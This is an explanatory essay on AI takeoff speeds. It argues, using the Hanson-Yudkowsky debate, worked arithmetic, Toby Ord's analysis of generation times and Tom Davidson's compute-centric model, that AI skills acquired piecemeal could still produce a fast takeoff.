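# Why AI skills could accumulate piecemeal and takeoff still be fast

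## What do "piecemeal", "continuous" and "fast" mean in debates about AI takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that does a modest share of people's cognitive work to AI that outperforms people at nearly all of it. A fast takeoff lasts months to about two years. A slow one lasts longer, perhaps decades. The length matters because it determines how much time governments, companies and safety researchers have to notice what is happening and respond.

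The idea of AI takeoff is older than the term. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later notion of a singularity to his paper. His argument does not establish how long the explosion would last or how people would get to the first such machine.

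Many people expect AI to become superhuman without any single decisive invention. On this many-skills picture, general competence and agency (the capacity to pursue goals over long stretches without help) consist of many skills that AI systems acquire bit by bit. A gradualist is someone who accepts this picture, whatever they think about speed. Some gradualists conclude that takeoff will therefore be slow. The question is whether the passage to superhuman AI must take a long time if AI competence accumulates skill by skill.

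### Four questions inside "slow" and "gradual"

Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) lists about a dozen definitions. Barnett was annoyed that people would argue for a slow or fast takeoff but, when he asked what they meant, describe something quite different from what the words suggested. Most of the definitions combine answers to four questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

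The debate is partly about where AI competence comes from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expects it to come from a discovery. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) calls this the "secret sauce" view and gives Yudkowsky's example that the Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly at all, rather than quadrupling the wingspan of one that failed. The engineer Eric Drexler expects nearly the opposite. In Barnett's summary, Drexler thinks AI will be modular, with separate systems each mastering a task before any one system can do the whole range as well. "Piecemeal" in this debate refers to views like Drexler's, though a gradualist can also think that one system will collect all the skills.

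Progress is continuous when it has no large jumps from one system to the next. The researcher Katja Grace, whom Barnett quotes, proposed measuring a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate of progress. If scores on a test have been rising by two points a year and a new system adds twenty, that is a ten-year jump. The size of the jump depends heavily on the test. Alexander asks the reader to imagine an AI whose "effective IQ" triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. The year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper about it in a third-tier journal, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. People living through this would be sure that progress had jumped, even though the underlying rate never changed.

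A smooth takeoff can be fast or slow in calendar time. A commenter on a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong gave an example. Suppose that developers can reach superintelligence just by training larger systems, that the first AI able to transform the economy needs 3 × 10³³ computing operations, and that superintelligence needs 10³⁴. Capability rises smoothly throughout, but the two milestones are only about a factor of three apart, and developers might close that gap in a year. The example also shows how takeoff differs from what forecasters call timelines, meaning the wait before powerful AI arrives. Somebody in 2000 could have predicted a thirty-year wait followed by a one-year takeoff without contradiction.

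Finally, the gains may go to one project or spread over the world economy. People often classify the economist Robin Hanson's view as "slow takeoff" because Hanson expected the gains to spread, but Barnett points out that Hanson also thought world output might come to double within months. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* sorts authors by their answers to these questions and shows that they combine them in different ways. Its entry for the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has no discontinuity, but one project still gets far ahead of everyone else. The page's discontinuity column itself mixes the question of jumps with the question of concentration, because it covers whether one project suddenly has much better AI than the rest of the world combined.

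### Definitions of takeoff speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it would take to get from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly more capable than all of present humanity put together. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes, hours or days. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* describes two milestones along the way. The first is "crossover", when the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. The second comes later, when a single system matches the capability of the whole of civilisation.

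Bostrom's bands matter for reading older arguments because a takeoff of eighteen months is fast by the definition at the start of this section but only moderate by his. Someone who dismisses "fast takeoff" may object to a takeoff over a weekend but not to one over eighteen months.

Bostrom's definition is also weaker on when takeoff starts and ends. AI is likely to pass people in some fields while it trails them badly in others, so "human-level" may not refer to any particular moment. The researcher Tobias Baumann made this objection, according to Barnett, and suggested tracking how quickly autonomous AI's share of the world's economic activity rises. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) still uses calendar time, but measures from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate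 all of them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on world output rather than a measure of intelligence. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year, and fast otherwise. Barnett adds a third outcome, "no takeoff", in which output never doubles in a single year.

World output now grows a little under 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. So even in the "slow" scenario of Christiano's test, the economy grows more than six times as fast as it does today before it reaches a one-year doubling.

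A reply under the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example of how this could happen. In the example, AI can replace human work perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output is set at 100, and AI output triples every year, running roughly 1, 4, 11, 33, 100, 300. Total output first doubles within a single year at the end, when it goes from 200 to 400. Over the four years before that, it rose from about 101 to 200, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to carry it past a full doubling. This world therefore passes the test for a slow takeoff, even though AI goes from producing about a hundredth of what people produce to three times as much in five years.

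If AI output grows tenfold a year, the result changes. The first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only 12.5, and it takes the total from 112.5 to 225. In the four years before that, total output has not come close to doubling. The test therefore measures how abruptly growth speeds up.

Christiano's test and Bostrom's can also give different results for the same events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, note that this happens if capabilities rise sharply inside laboratories before anyone deploys them. They therefore separate takeoff, the speed at which capabilities improve, from diffusion, the speed at which the economy changes in response. Yudkowsky often uses the example of self-driving cars. Alexander explains that if regulators keep a working one off the roads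 for years, output statistics will show no effect, however quickly AI is improving elsewhere. A definition based on capability and calendar time is therefore better suited to asking how quickly AI acquires skills.

The remaining definitions concern smoothness. Barnett defines continuous takeoff as development roughly in line with what one would have expected by extrapolating from past progress. That expectation depends on which period one extrapolates from. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so a careful forecaster extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated the nineteenth. Critics also pointed out to Barnett that a curve can be mathematically continuous and still rise almost vertically. Definitions of this kind don't specify duration, so a smooth takeoff could take ten months or forty years.

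### The dispute over the term "slow takeoff"

Christiano's usage caught on, and "slow takeoff" came to mean smooth takeoff. Raemon (2024), a LessWrong writer, complained in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that this usage had wasted a great deal of time. Raemon had assumed for years that a slow takeoff was one that took longer on the calendar. The mistake was easy to make because Christiano happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and a longer wait for powerful AI. Raemon worried that policymakers new to the subject would hear "slow" and conclude that they had more time.

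Raemon weakly expected a smooth takeoff to be quicker than a sharp one. In a smooth takeoff, developers use each generation of AI to help build the next, so AI starts contributing to the research early. In a sharp one, nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end. Alexander, in the later essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, described this in terms of a graph on which the "slow" curve is higher than the "fast" one at every point.

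That picture holds only if both curves reach superhuman AI on the same date. If the smooth curve is shifted a decade later, it falls below the sharp one for much of the way. Smooth progress may reach superhuman AI sooner when measured from today, but it may well take longer when measured from the first seriously useful AI, because useful AI arrives early if progress is smooth. One commenter told Raemon that the interval from transformatively useful AI to generally superhuman AI was what needed a name, and that neither "smooth" nor "sharp" named it.

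Raemon ran a poll on replacement terms, with options including smooth and sharp, soft and hard, long and short, and hare and tortoise. Another commenter objected to all such pairs, since "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and suggested stating a start point, an end point and a length instead. Somebody else proposed putting the unit in the name, as in "months-long takeoff". This would probably help, since people in the thread understood Christiano's slow takeoff differently. One participant recalled a description of it as the industrial revolution run a hundred times faster, which would take a year and a half if the original took 150 years. At that length, the best-known slow takeoff in the literature would be fast in calendar time. Someone replied that Christiano had probably meant something more like five to ten years.

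### Four imaginary takeoffs

Suppose that a company's AI systems can handle tax returns, customer letters and simple programming, and that the rest of people's cognitive work consists of 7,800 other skills, such as drafting leases, reading X-rays and planning a bus network. The systems gain a hundred of these skills a week, each through its own course of training. Progress is steady, and no engineer ever has a breakthrough idea. The systems have all the skills after 78 weeks, so this piecemeal takeoff takes a year and a half.

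Suppose a second company has the same list of skills, but people must collect the data for each one by hand, and the company manages five a week. It finishes after thirty years. A visitor who spent a day at either company would see a few unremarkable skills under construction, and would need to ask about the rate to learn anything about when it would finish.

Takeoff can also be fast if it happens in a single step. Suppose a research group has programs that do a modest share of office work and have stopped improving. A student finds the flaw in how the programs learn. The group fixes it and retrains them, and three months later the programs outperform people at nearly everything.

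But the student's discovery could just as well begin a slow takeoff. Suppose the corrected method runs only on a rare kind of chip, and performance at every task improves gradually with the number of chips. No further discovery is needed, but factories take twenty-five years to make enough chips, and during that time each system is only slightly better than the one before.

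## Why do gradualists often expect a slow takeoff?

Gradualists who expect a slow takeoff start from a view of intelligence that Robin Hanson has defended since 2008, mostly against Eliezer Yudkowsky. Two companies could share the same view of competence even if one added five skills a week and the other added a hundred. These gradualists are in effect assuming that AI developers resemble the slower company.

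### Intelligence as a long list of skills

Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean average ability across a great many mental tasks. A machine with high average ability probably needs thousands of good modules, each useful for some of the tasks, so there is no one place to make it smarter. He once imagined someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry as a single object, but industry actually took thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places. Hanson thinks people who expect one project to invent superintelligence are making the same mistake.

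Hanson also wrote a parody, "The Betterness Explosion", in June 2011, which *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists among his main pieces on AI. In it, someone discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and to improve the theory itself. After a few rounds, the discoverer takes over the world. The story is silly because "better" covers countless unrelated improvements, and Hanson thinks "intelligence" is a similar word. One reader objected that better tea and better cars obviously share no mechanism, whereas different kinds of thinking might. The parody doesn't answer this objection, because the two sides disagree about whether thinking has such a mechanism.

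Hanson's historical argument is more substantial. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from 2008 and a live debate from 2011 ("foom" is slang for an AI's sudden self-improvement). Hanson's main example is Douglas Engelbart, whose team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, in 1968. Engelbart planned for the team to use its tools to build better tools, and then use those to build still better ones. The team was skilled, and Engelbart understood how computers would be useful long before most people did. But the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that making a tool effective usually takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones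 usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Eric Drexler's essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* applies a similar picture to AI research, describing it as many tasks that specialised tools take over one after another. One example is calculating gradients, which developers use to adjust a neural network so that it makes fewer errors. Researchers used to derive them by hand for each type of model. Once software such as Theano did this automatically, many more people could build neural networks and try new designs. Another example is searching for good training settings, where smarter methods often need only a tenth as many trials as testing every combination. Drexler expects thousands of such tools, coordinated by people and by other tools, to be general as a group even if no single tool is.

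Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, wrote *State of play of AI progress* (2025) in reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI research speeds up a hundredfold within a few years. Lambert thinks AI seldom gets good at a field unless researchers concentrate on it. Much of that work is laborious. Researchers look through data, make new data that resembles the tasks on a popular test, and train many versions of a model to add new abilities without spoiling old ones. Progress then looks like a long series of separate efforts, each making models reliable at something they used to fail at. Lambert expects research to get easier and faster, but doesn't expect an obvious acceleration.

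### Yudkowsky's compact general ability

Yudkowsky doesn't deny that an AI would need to know an enormous number of things, but he thinks that acquiring them depends mostly on a fairly compact ability to think and learn. In the live debate he said that human intelligence doesn't look "sliced into lots of little pieces". To him it looks like a handful of major systems working together, much as the body has one heart rather than a hundred little ones. A team that built the first working version of those systems could have it learn everything else and test which of its own mental processes worked best.

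His evidence comes mainly from people and apes. Humans have completely outcompeted chimpanzees, their close relatives, and no chimpanzee can work as a scientist. Humans also invented science, which produced progress in fields that have little to do with one another. And people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists summarise as a common factor, g. If mental abilities were thousands of separately acquired skills, one might expect people's strengths in them to be largely unrelated.

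Hanson answers each of these. He thinks humans beat chimpanzees by accumulating knowledge through culture, which gives little benefit until there is enough of it to sustain itself. A modest difference between brains could then have had a huge effect. Science needed enough people communicating with one another, but no change in brains. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces his suggestion about g, which is that each mental task draws on many distinct modules. Abilities would then correlate because tasks share modules.

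Modern language models offer some support for both Hanson and Yudkowsky. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways, which fits Hanson's view. But both models use a simple design that learns law, chemistry and programming by the same procedure, and much of the improvement between them probably came from using far more computing power. That fits Yudkowsky's view much better. Hanson seems to have been closer to the truth about developers' daily work, and Yudkowsky about how much one learning method can cover.

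### The inference from many skills to a slow takeoff

Suppose, though, that Hanson is right about how competence is built. The argument for a slow takeoff then goes like this:

1. General competence consists of many skills.
2. Each skill needs work of its own.
3. The supply of that work grows slowly.
4. Therefore takeoff is slow.

The first two lines come from the many-skills picture and give the total amount of work. A large amount of work takes a long time only if there are few workers or they are slow. Suppose that AI still lacks 8,000 skills and that each takes ten person-years of work, for a total of 80,000. With 4,000 people, this takes twenty years. Now suppose that the project starts at the same rate but its pace doubles every three months, because AI systems take on more and more of the work. It completes 1,000 person-years of work in the first quarter, 2,000 in the second, and so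 on up to 32,000 in the sixth, for a total of 63,000. It finishes early in the seventh quarter, about nineteen months after it started.

So the conclusion depends on the premise that the supply of work grows slowly. Somebody can accept everything Hanson says about modules and still reject that premise, as Drexler does. In his essay, Drexler describes a gradual accumulation of capabilities with no sudden leaps, and says of AI research that "automation accelerates automation". Relaxing one bottleneck makes only a small difference, but removing all of them would be a revolution. Drexler doesn't say how long this will take, and his picture of thousands of tools is compatible with several timescales.

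In the argument over Engelbart, Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of what his team did. If a tool becomes 50 percent better but accounts for only 5 percent of the team's performance, the team improves by 2.5 percent, which may be too little to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half of the performance, the gain is 25 percent, and the next improvement is much more likely to follow. Copying and pasting saves a writer some typing, but most of the labour of writing is thinking, which Engelbart's tools couldn't improve. An AI that did the thinking would improve that larger part. This argument doesn't depend on a single great insight. Engelbart may well have needed thousands of small ones, and his tools did little of the work of producing them.

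Hanson's response does support the premise of slow supply, but it draws on economic history rather than his view of the mind. Economies are full of loops in which one improvement helps produce the next. A larger population has more people to invent things, for instance, and cheaper transport lets industries operate on a larger scale. Such loops have existed for a long time without making growth accelerate continually. This makes it reasonable to be cautious about any new loop, but Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains did the inventing in every case, and that nobody could speed up or redesign those brains.

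Lambert, too, has separate reasons for thinking that the supply of work will grow slowly. Each new task costs more to master than the last as training gets more expensive. Companies are short of computing power and won't give billions of dollars' worth of it to automated researchers. Good research also relies on hunches about data, and Lambert doubts that AI will have good ones soon. A commenter defending the possibility of a fast takeoff replied that *AI 2027* already assumes that research is messy. In that scenario, AI systems first become superhuman programmers, and people working without AI help would need about five more years to turn them into superhuman researchers. Those systems would then do the messy data work as well. Neither disputed that there is a lot of this work, but they disagreed about when AI could do it. The research speed-ups that developers and evaluators measured in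 2026 now bear on that question.

### Could skills be too different to speed each other up?

A gradualist can try to argue that many skills will arrive slowly by adding that they are so unlike that no improvement speeds up the learning of most of them. Getting better at contract law would then do nothing for reading X-rays, and a better way of teaching one would be useless for the other. Hanson has said something close to this. He thinks there isn't much of a general skill of learning, so to get much better at learning, a project would have to get much better at hundreds of specific kinds of it. He has also pointed out that most software is fragile, so programmers spend much of their time writing new modules that resemble old ones but work in slightly different circumstances.

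The best historical case for this is probably Cyc, the computer scientist Doug Lenat's attempt to give a computer a vast amount of everyday knowledge. Lenat had concluded from an earlier program that "the more one knows, the faster one can learn". If so, skills and knowledge acquired piecemeal would make it faster to acquire more. But Hanson noted in 2011 that Cyc contained a great deal of knowledge and still didn't learn fast. He allowed that it might not contain enough yet, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

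The claim implies a slow takeoff only if inputs that every skill uses, such as computing power and training methods, matter little. Hanson's own account of AI history is hard to reconcile with that. He says that most successes came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, and the same cheaper hardware can run a chess program or a translator.

For this argument to hold, the work of teaching skills would also have to be as varied as the skills themselves. Drafting a lease has little in common with reading an X-ray, but training an AI to do either requires collecting examples, deciding what counts as a good answer, running the training and reviewing the mistakes. If one AI system could do most of this for both fields, the capacity to teach skills could grow quickly even if the skills were very different. A project with enough workers or computers could also build thousands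 of unrelated skills at the same time, because they don't depend on each other.

One test of the claim that no improvement reaches most skills is whether abilities in different fields rise together. The human evidence doesn't settle the matter, as a small calculation shows. Imagine a mind with 100 independent, equally important modules, in which each task draws on 50 at random. Any two tasks will share about 25 modules, so people's scores on them will have a correlation of about 0.5. A common factor like g can therefore appear without any central ability, as Hanson says. But in this mind, improving any one module helps with half of all tasks. Hanson's explanation of g therefore counts against the claim, or at least makes its strong form harder to believe.

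Scores that rise together are hard to interpret, as Lambert's 2025 account of AI models shows. One underlying ability may be driving them all, or developers may only have worked on several fields at once. Popular tests of general knowledge, graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair tend to go from publication to solved in about eighteen months. Lambert says that none of these tests is truly unseen, because developers treat them as training goals and pay for new data that looks almost identical to the questions. Models first scored 0 to 5 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many subjects. Soon afterwards, models whose training could include data in the right format scored above 20 percent, and scores have since gone much higher.

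Some of Lambert's evidence does suggest that fields progress separately. Robotics has advanced slowly while language models quickly got better at reasoning. Robots differ in the actions they can take, and their surroundings and parts keep changing, so a method that works on one robot may need a lot of adapting for the next. Lambert expects progress on other new kinds of tasks to be more like robotics than like reasoning.

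Other parts of the same account support the opposite conclusion. While training Tülu 3, a family of language models, Lambert's team added a small set of artificial examples of following instructions, and the models also got better at mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find and doesn't think developers can produce such effects on demand. But larger training runs, which developers had not designed specifically for mathematics, also helped make mathematics manageable for language models. And the cost of reaching a given score has fallen partly because training in general has become much more efficient.

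On this evidence, many skills still need deliberate attention, which supports the premise that each takes work of its own. The amount of attention needed seems to be falling across many fields at once, though less so in robotics. A cleaner test would track scores in fields that no developer had trained for. If those scores rose along with the rest, that would be strong evidence of a shared ability, but if they stayed flat for years, the gradualist's claim would look much stronger than it does now.

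### The explosion that Hanson rejects

Hanson's case against "foom" is directed at a "local" explosion, not at fast change in general. In the passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he describes one small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finding a powerful innovation in the design of its AI. The AI finds more innovations, the team keeps them secret, and within days to months the AI is more powerful than the rest of the world economy put together. Hanson says this sounds like the plot of a super-villain comic and gives fifteen reasons to doubt it. Most of them concern where progress comes from. For example, he argues that overall design has mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research, and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. These are good reasons to doubt that one project could outrun everybody else, but few of them would count against a rapid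 advance by the whole industry.

In the 2008 posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and he thought Yudkowsky would put it at more than 10 percent. But that year Hanson had also written about the rare occasions when growth in the world as a whole sped up dramatically, such as the beginnings of farming and industry. He concluded that if another followed the pattern, the transition would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to month.

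His later forecast is slightly less extreme. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical post from 2023, quotes him as expecting a transition sometime in the next few centuries, probably to an economy dominated by AI. The transition would last roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. Another transition, to still faster growth, might follow within a year or two. Even if the economy now doubles every 15 years, as Hanson assumes, rather than every 25, doubling every three months would be 60 times as fast.

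Hanson isn't forecasting a fast takeoff in that passage, because ten years is too long to count as one. There are also good reasons not to rely on his numbers. They come from a handful of past transitions, and one objection in the critical post is that extending such a pattern to machines that can improve themselves needs a rule to justify it. Hanson himself put the chance that the pattern would fail at between a quarter and a half. He also thinks the new economy might run on emulations, which are working copies of human brains in computers. These would arrive with a full set of human skills, so nobody would have to build the skills one at a time.

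The forecast shows that Hanson sees no conflict between piecemeal innovation and very rapid growth. He even uses the small size of innovations to explain why growth has been so steady within each era. A typical innovation is tiny compared with the world economy, so no single one changes the total much. An economy that doubled every three months would still grow through a great many small improvements, but they would arrive much faster than they do now.

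## How can thousands of small steps fit into a short time?

If a project's AI systems still lack 10,000 skills and gain 500 a year, they will need twenty years to gain them all. But suppose the rate doubles after every 1,000 skills, perhaps because the systems take over more of the teaching. The first 1,000 skills still take two years, but the next 1,000 take one year, the 1,000 after that take six months, and so on. All 10,000 then take just under four years.

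The rate will probably stop doubling at some point. If the project can add at most 4,000 skills a year, its rate stops rising once it has acquired the first 3,000. The other 7,000 take 1.75 years, for a total of 5.25 years.

| Skills acquired | Constant rate | Doubling rate | Doubling rate, at most 4,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2,000 | 4 years | 3 years | 3 years |
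| 3,000 | 6 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 4,000 | 8 years | 3.75 years | 3.75 years |
| 5,000 | 10 years | 3.88 years | 4 years |
| 10,000 | 20 years | just under 4 years | 5.25 years |

The project acquires its skills one at a time in every column, and no step is larger than any other.

The length of the list matters much less when the rate is rising. Doubling the list from 10,000 skills to 20,000 adds twenty years to the constant-rate project, two and a half years to the capped one, and about a day and a half to the uncapped one.

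In the uncapped column, the project acquires its last 1,000 skills in about 34 hours, which is too fast to take literally. The acceleration could also be much weaker. If the rate rose by only 10 percent after each 1,000 skills, acquiring the whole list would take about thirteen and a half years.

Takeoff begins when AI does a modest share of people's cognitive work. If it began at the first skill, neither accelerating project would have a fast takeoff, because neither completes the list within two years. But if the systems start doing that share of the work after acquiring 2,000 of the skills, the remaining 8,000 take just under a year without the cap and two years and three months with it.

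### Rounds of improvement

An endless series of improvements can, in principle, fit into a finite period. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI doing the research that makes computers faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, retells his argument. Each time computers double in speed, the artificial researchers running on them also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Ord doesn't expect this to happen. Each doubling of computer speed has needed more labour and money than the last, physics limits how good chips can get, and factories need time to produce each new generation.

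Most recent models of AI improving AI describe it as a continuous process. They take some measure of capability, A, and assume that its rate of growth depends on its present level:

dA/dt = kAᵖ

Here k is a constant, and the exponent p determines the kind of growth. If p is 1, capability grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If p is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and the curve reaches infinity on a particular date. If p is 2, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Mathematicians call such a date a singularity, which here means only that the curve approaches a vertical line on the graph. In the simplest models, whether p exceeds 1 depends on the returns to research effort, meaning how many times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

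Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects real capabilities to become infinite. A curve of this kind might describe AI progress well for a while and then stop fitting, just as exponential growth describes a population well until it gets crowded. He objects instead that the equation makes every improvement feed back into research immediately. In practice, researchers have to come up with an idea, test it, train a new model with it and put that model to work before the improvement can help produce the next one.

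Ord compares this with the howl from a microphone placed too close to a loudspeaker. The sound has to reach the microphone, go down the wire and come out of the speaker before it can get louder. If they were thirty metres apart, the volume would rise in steps of about a tenth of a second, short enough to ignore. The steps in AI research are much longer. An AI system might redesign its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and organises its work, within seconds. A better method for the main stage of training takes months to develop and use, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

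Ord calls the time needed to go once around such a loop the generation time. The term comes from the study of populations and epidemics, where it refers to the average time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. The total time for a series of rounds is the sum of their generation times, and the total improvement is the sum of the gains. Ord proves that capability grows without limit by some finite date exactly when two conditions both hold:

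1. The lengths of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite total.
2. The gains from all the rounds, added together, exceed every finite number.

If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the lengths have a finite total, infinitely many rounds happen within that total time, and capability passes every level unless the gains also add up to something finite.

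Rounds can keep getting shorter and still take unlimited time in total. This happens with rounds of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, because the third and fourth together last more than half a year, as do the next four together, the next eight together, and so on. Rounds of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on shrink faster, and all of them together last only about 1.64 years.

The gains, however, can be very modest. Adding the same amount in every round is enough, because infinitely many equal amounts add up to infinity. Even shrinking gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough, because their sum is also infinite. Ord gives two extreme examples. In one, capability multiplies by a colossal and growing factor in every round, but the lengths of the rounds shrink only as 1/n, where n is the number of the round. There is no singularity, because bigger gains can't make up for rounds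 that shorten too slowly. In the other, the gains shrink as 1/n, but the rounds shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n¹·⁰¹, and capability reaches infinity in finite time.

In Ord's setting, an explosion depends almost entirely on whether the rounds of research get shorter, though people who argue about explosions usually ask whether the improvements will get bigger. Gradualists may be right that each round adds only a few skills, but this alone doesn't rule out even the most explosive growth on Ord's list.

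Capability can't become infinite in a finite time if rounds have a minimum length. If every round takes at least a week, at most about 52 can happen in a year, and finitely many finite gains add up to a finite total, however large each gain is. In the 10,000-skill example, each block of 1,000 skills takes at least three months, which limits progress to 4,000 skills a year.

Ord thinks it is highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops are already very short, but they improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An AI that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold will probably find some improvements and then run out, because the model inside the scaffold stays the same. Research by AI might shorten the longer loops a lot, but each probably has some minimum length, such as the time it takes to train a model.

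### Fast growth without a singularity

Growth can still be faster than exponential when every round takes the same time, such as a year. If capability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current level, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. An exponential process would grow by the same percentage each round, but this one grows by 100 percent, then 200, 600 and 4,200. The same rule would produce a singularity in a continuous model, but with fixed rounds capability stays finite, however large it gets.

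Ord notes that in the usual continuous models, where growth depends on capability raised to a power, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Once rounds take time, growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite is the normal outcome. For example, if some measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and that pattern continued, the measure would stay finite on every date. Someone who knew only the usual models might see the same figures and infer that a singularity was coming.

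More generally, nobody can tell from returns over a limited period whether growth is heading for a singularity. The table shows a similar problem with a finite list. The capped and uncapped projects have the same record for the first 4,000 skills. After that, the uncapped project needs about three more months and the capped one eighteen. An observer with perfect data for nearly four years could be wrong about the remaining time by a factor of six. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, which would give observers evidence about how much shorter the rounds can get.

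Another difficulty is that the apparent speed of progress depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, which people use to rank players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. Some measures can even reach infinity without anything strange happening. If a machine makes fewer and fewer mistakes, the average time between them becomes infinite when its accuracy reaches 100 percent, yet the machine may still be unable to do anything outside the tasks in the test. Counting skills on a finite list avoids this particular confusion, because the count can't exceed the length of the list.

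Ord sketches one way an AI takeoff could go if generation times fell and then hit a minimum, assuming that each generation improves on the last by the same percentage. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at its usual pace. AI then does more and more of the work, generations get shorter, and growth is faster than exponential. When generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Eventually improvements run out and capability levels off. This might happen well below the best possible intelligence, since training data, neural network design or chips could reach their limits first. Even so, much of the important change could happen before then.

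A takeoff can also be fast without any of this acceleration, as with the company that steadily added a hundred skills a week. Ord similarly argues that if AI made AI research as a whole ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, developers would still make a decade's worth of progress every year. He thinks even that could be dangerous, partly because safety research and public understanding might not speed up as much.

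In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that AI's improvement of AI would probably not cause an explosion, though he stressed the word "probably". His theorem is compatible with either outcome, because it doesn't determine how quickly actual generation times will fall.

### Davidson's model of continuous progress

Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built the first detailed quantitative case that continuous progress could be quick. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives his median forecast for the length of takeoff, which is about three years, measured from when AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could readily do 100 percent. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganising work.

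The model places every AI system on a single scale of "effective compute", the number of computing operations used to train it, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. A new algorithm that gets the same result from half as many operations counts as a doubling of computing. As effective compute rises, AI becomes able to do more tasks, without any jumps.

Davidson's median guess was that training AI to do every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2020. The method came from Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated training requirements by comparison with the human brain. AI able to do 20 percent of tasks would need 10,000 times fewer operations. The length of takeoff therefore depends on how quickly developers can multiply effective compute by 10,000. This takes about 5.7 years if effective compute grows fivefold every year, and two years if it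 grows a hundredfold. Davidson thought growth in that period would probably exceed fivefold a year and could reach a hundredfold.

Two feedback loops make growth speed up in the model. As AI gets more useful, companies and investors spend more on chips, research and training. AI also does a growing share of AI research. Davidson expected that by the time AI could do 20 percent of tasks in the whole economy, it could do 20 to 40 percent of those in AI research and make that research perhaps 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. These effects start small but grow, and in the simulations automation shortens takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

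Assuming that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100, Davidson put the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year at about 25 percent, and less than ten years at about 80 percent. Counting only continuous scenarios, he put the chance of less than a year at about 15 percent. A three-year takeoff is slightly too long to be fast by the two-year definition, and Davidson expected AI to take perhaps another year to become much better than people at everything. Even so, his estimates are hard to reconcile with the idea that smooth progress must take decades.

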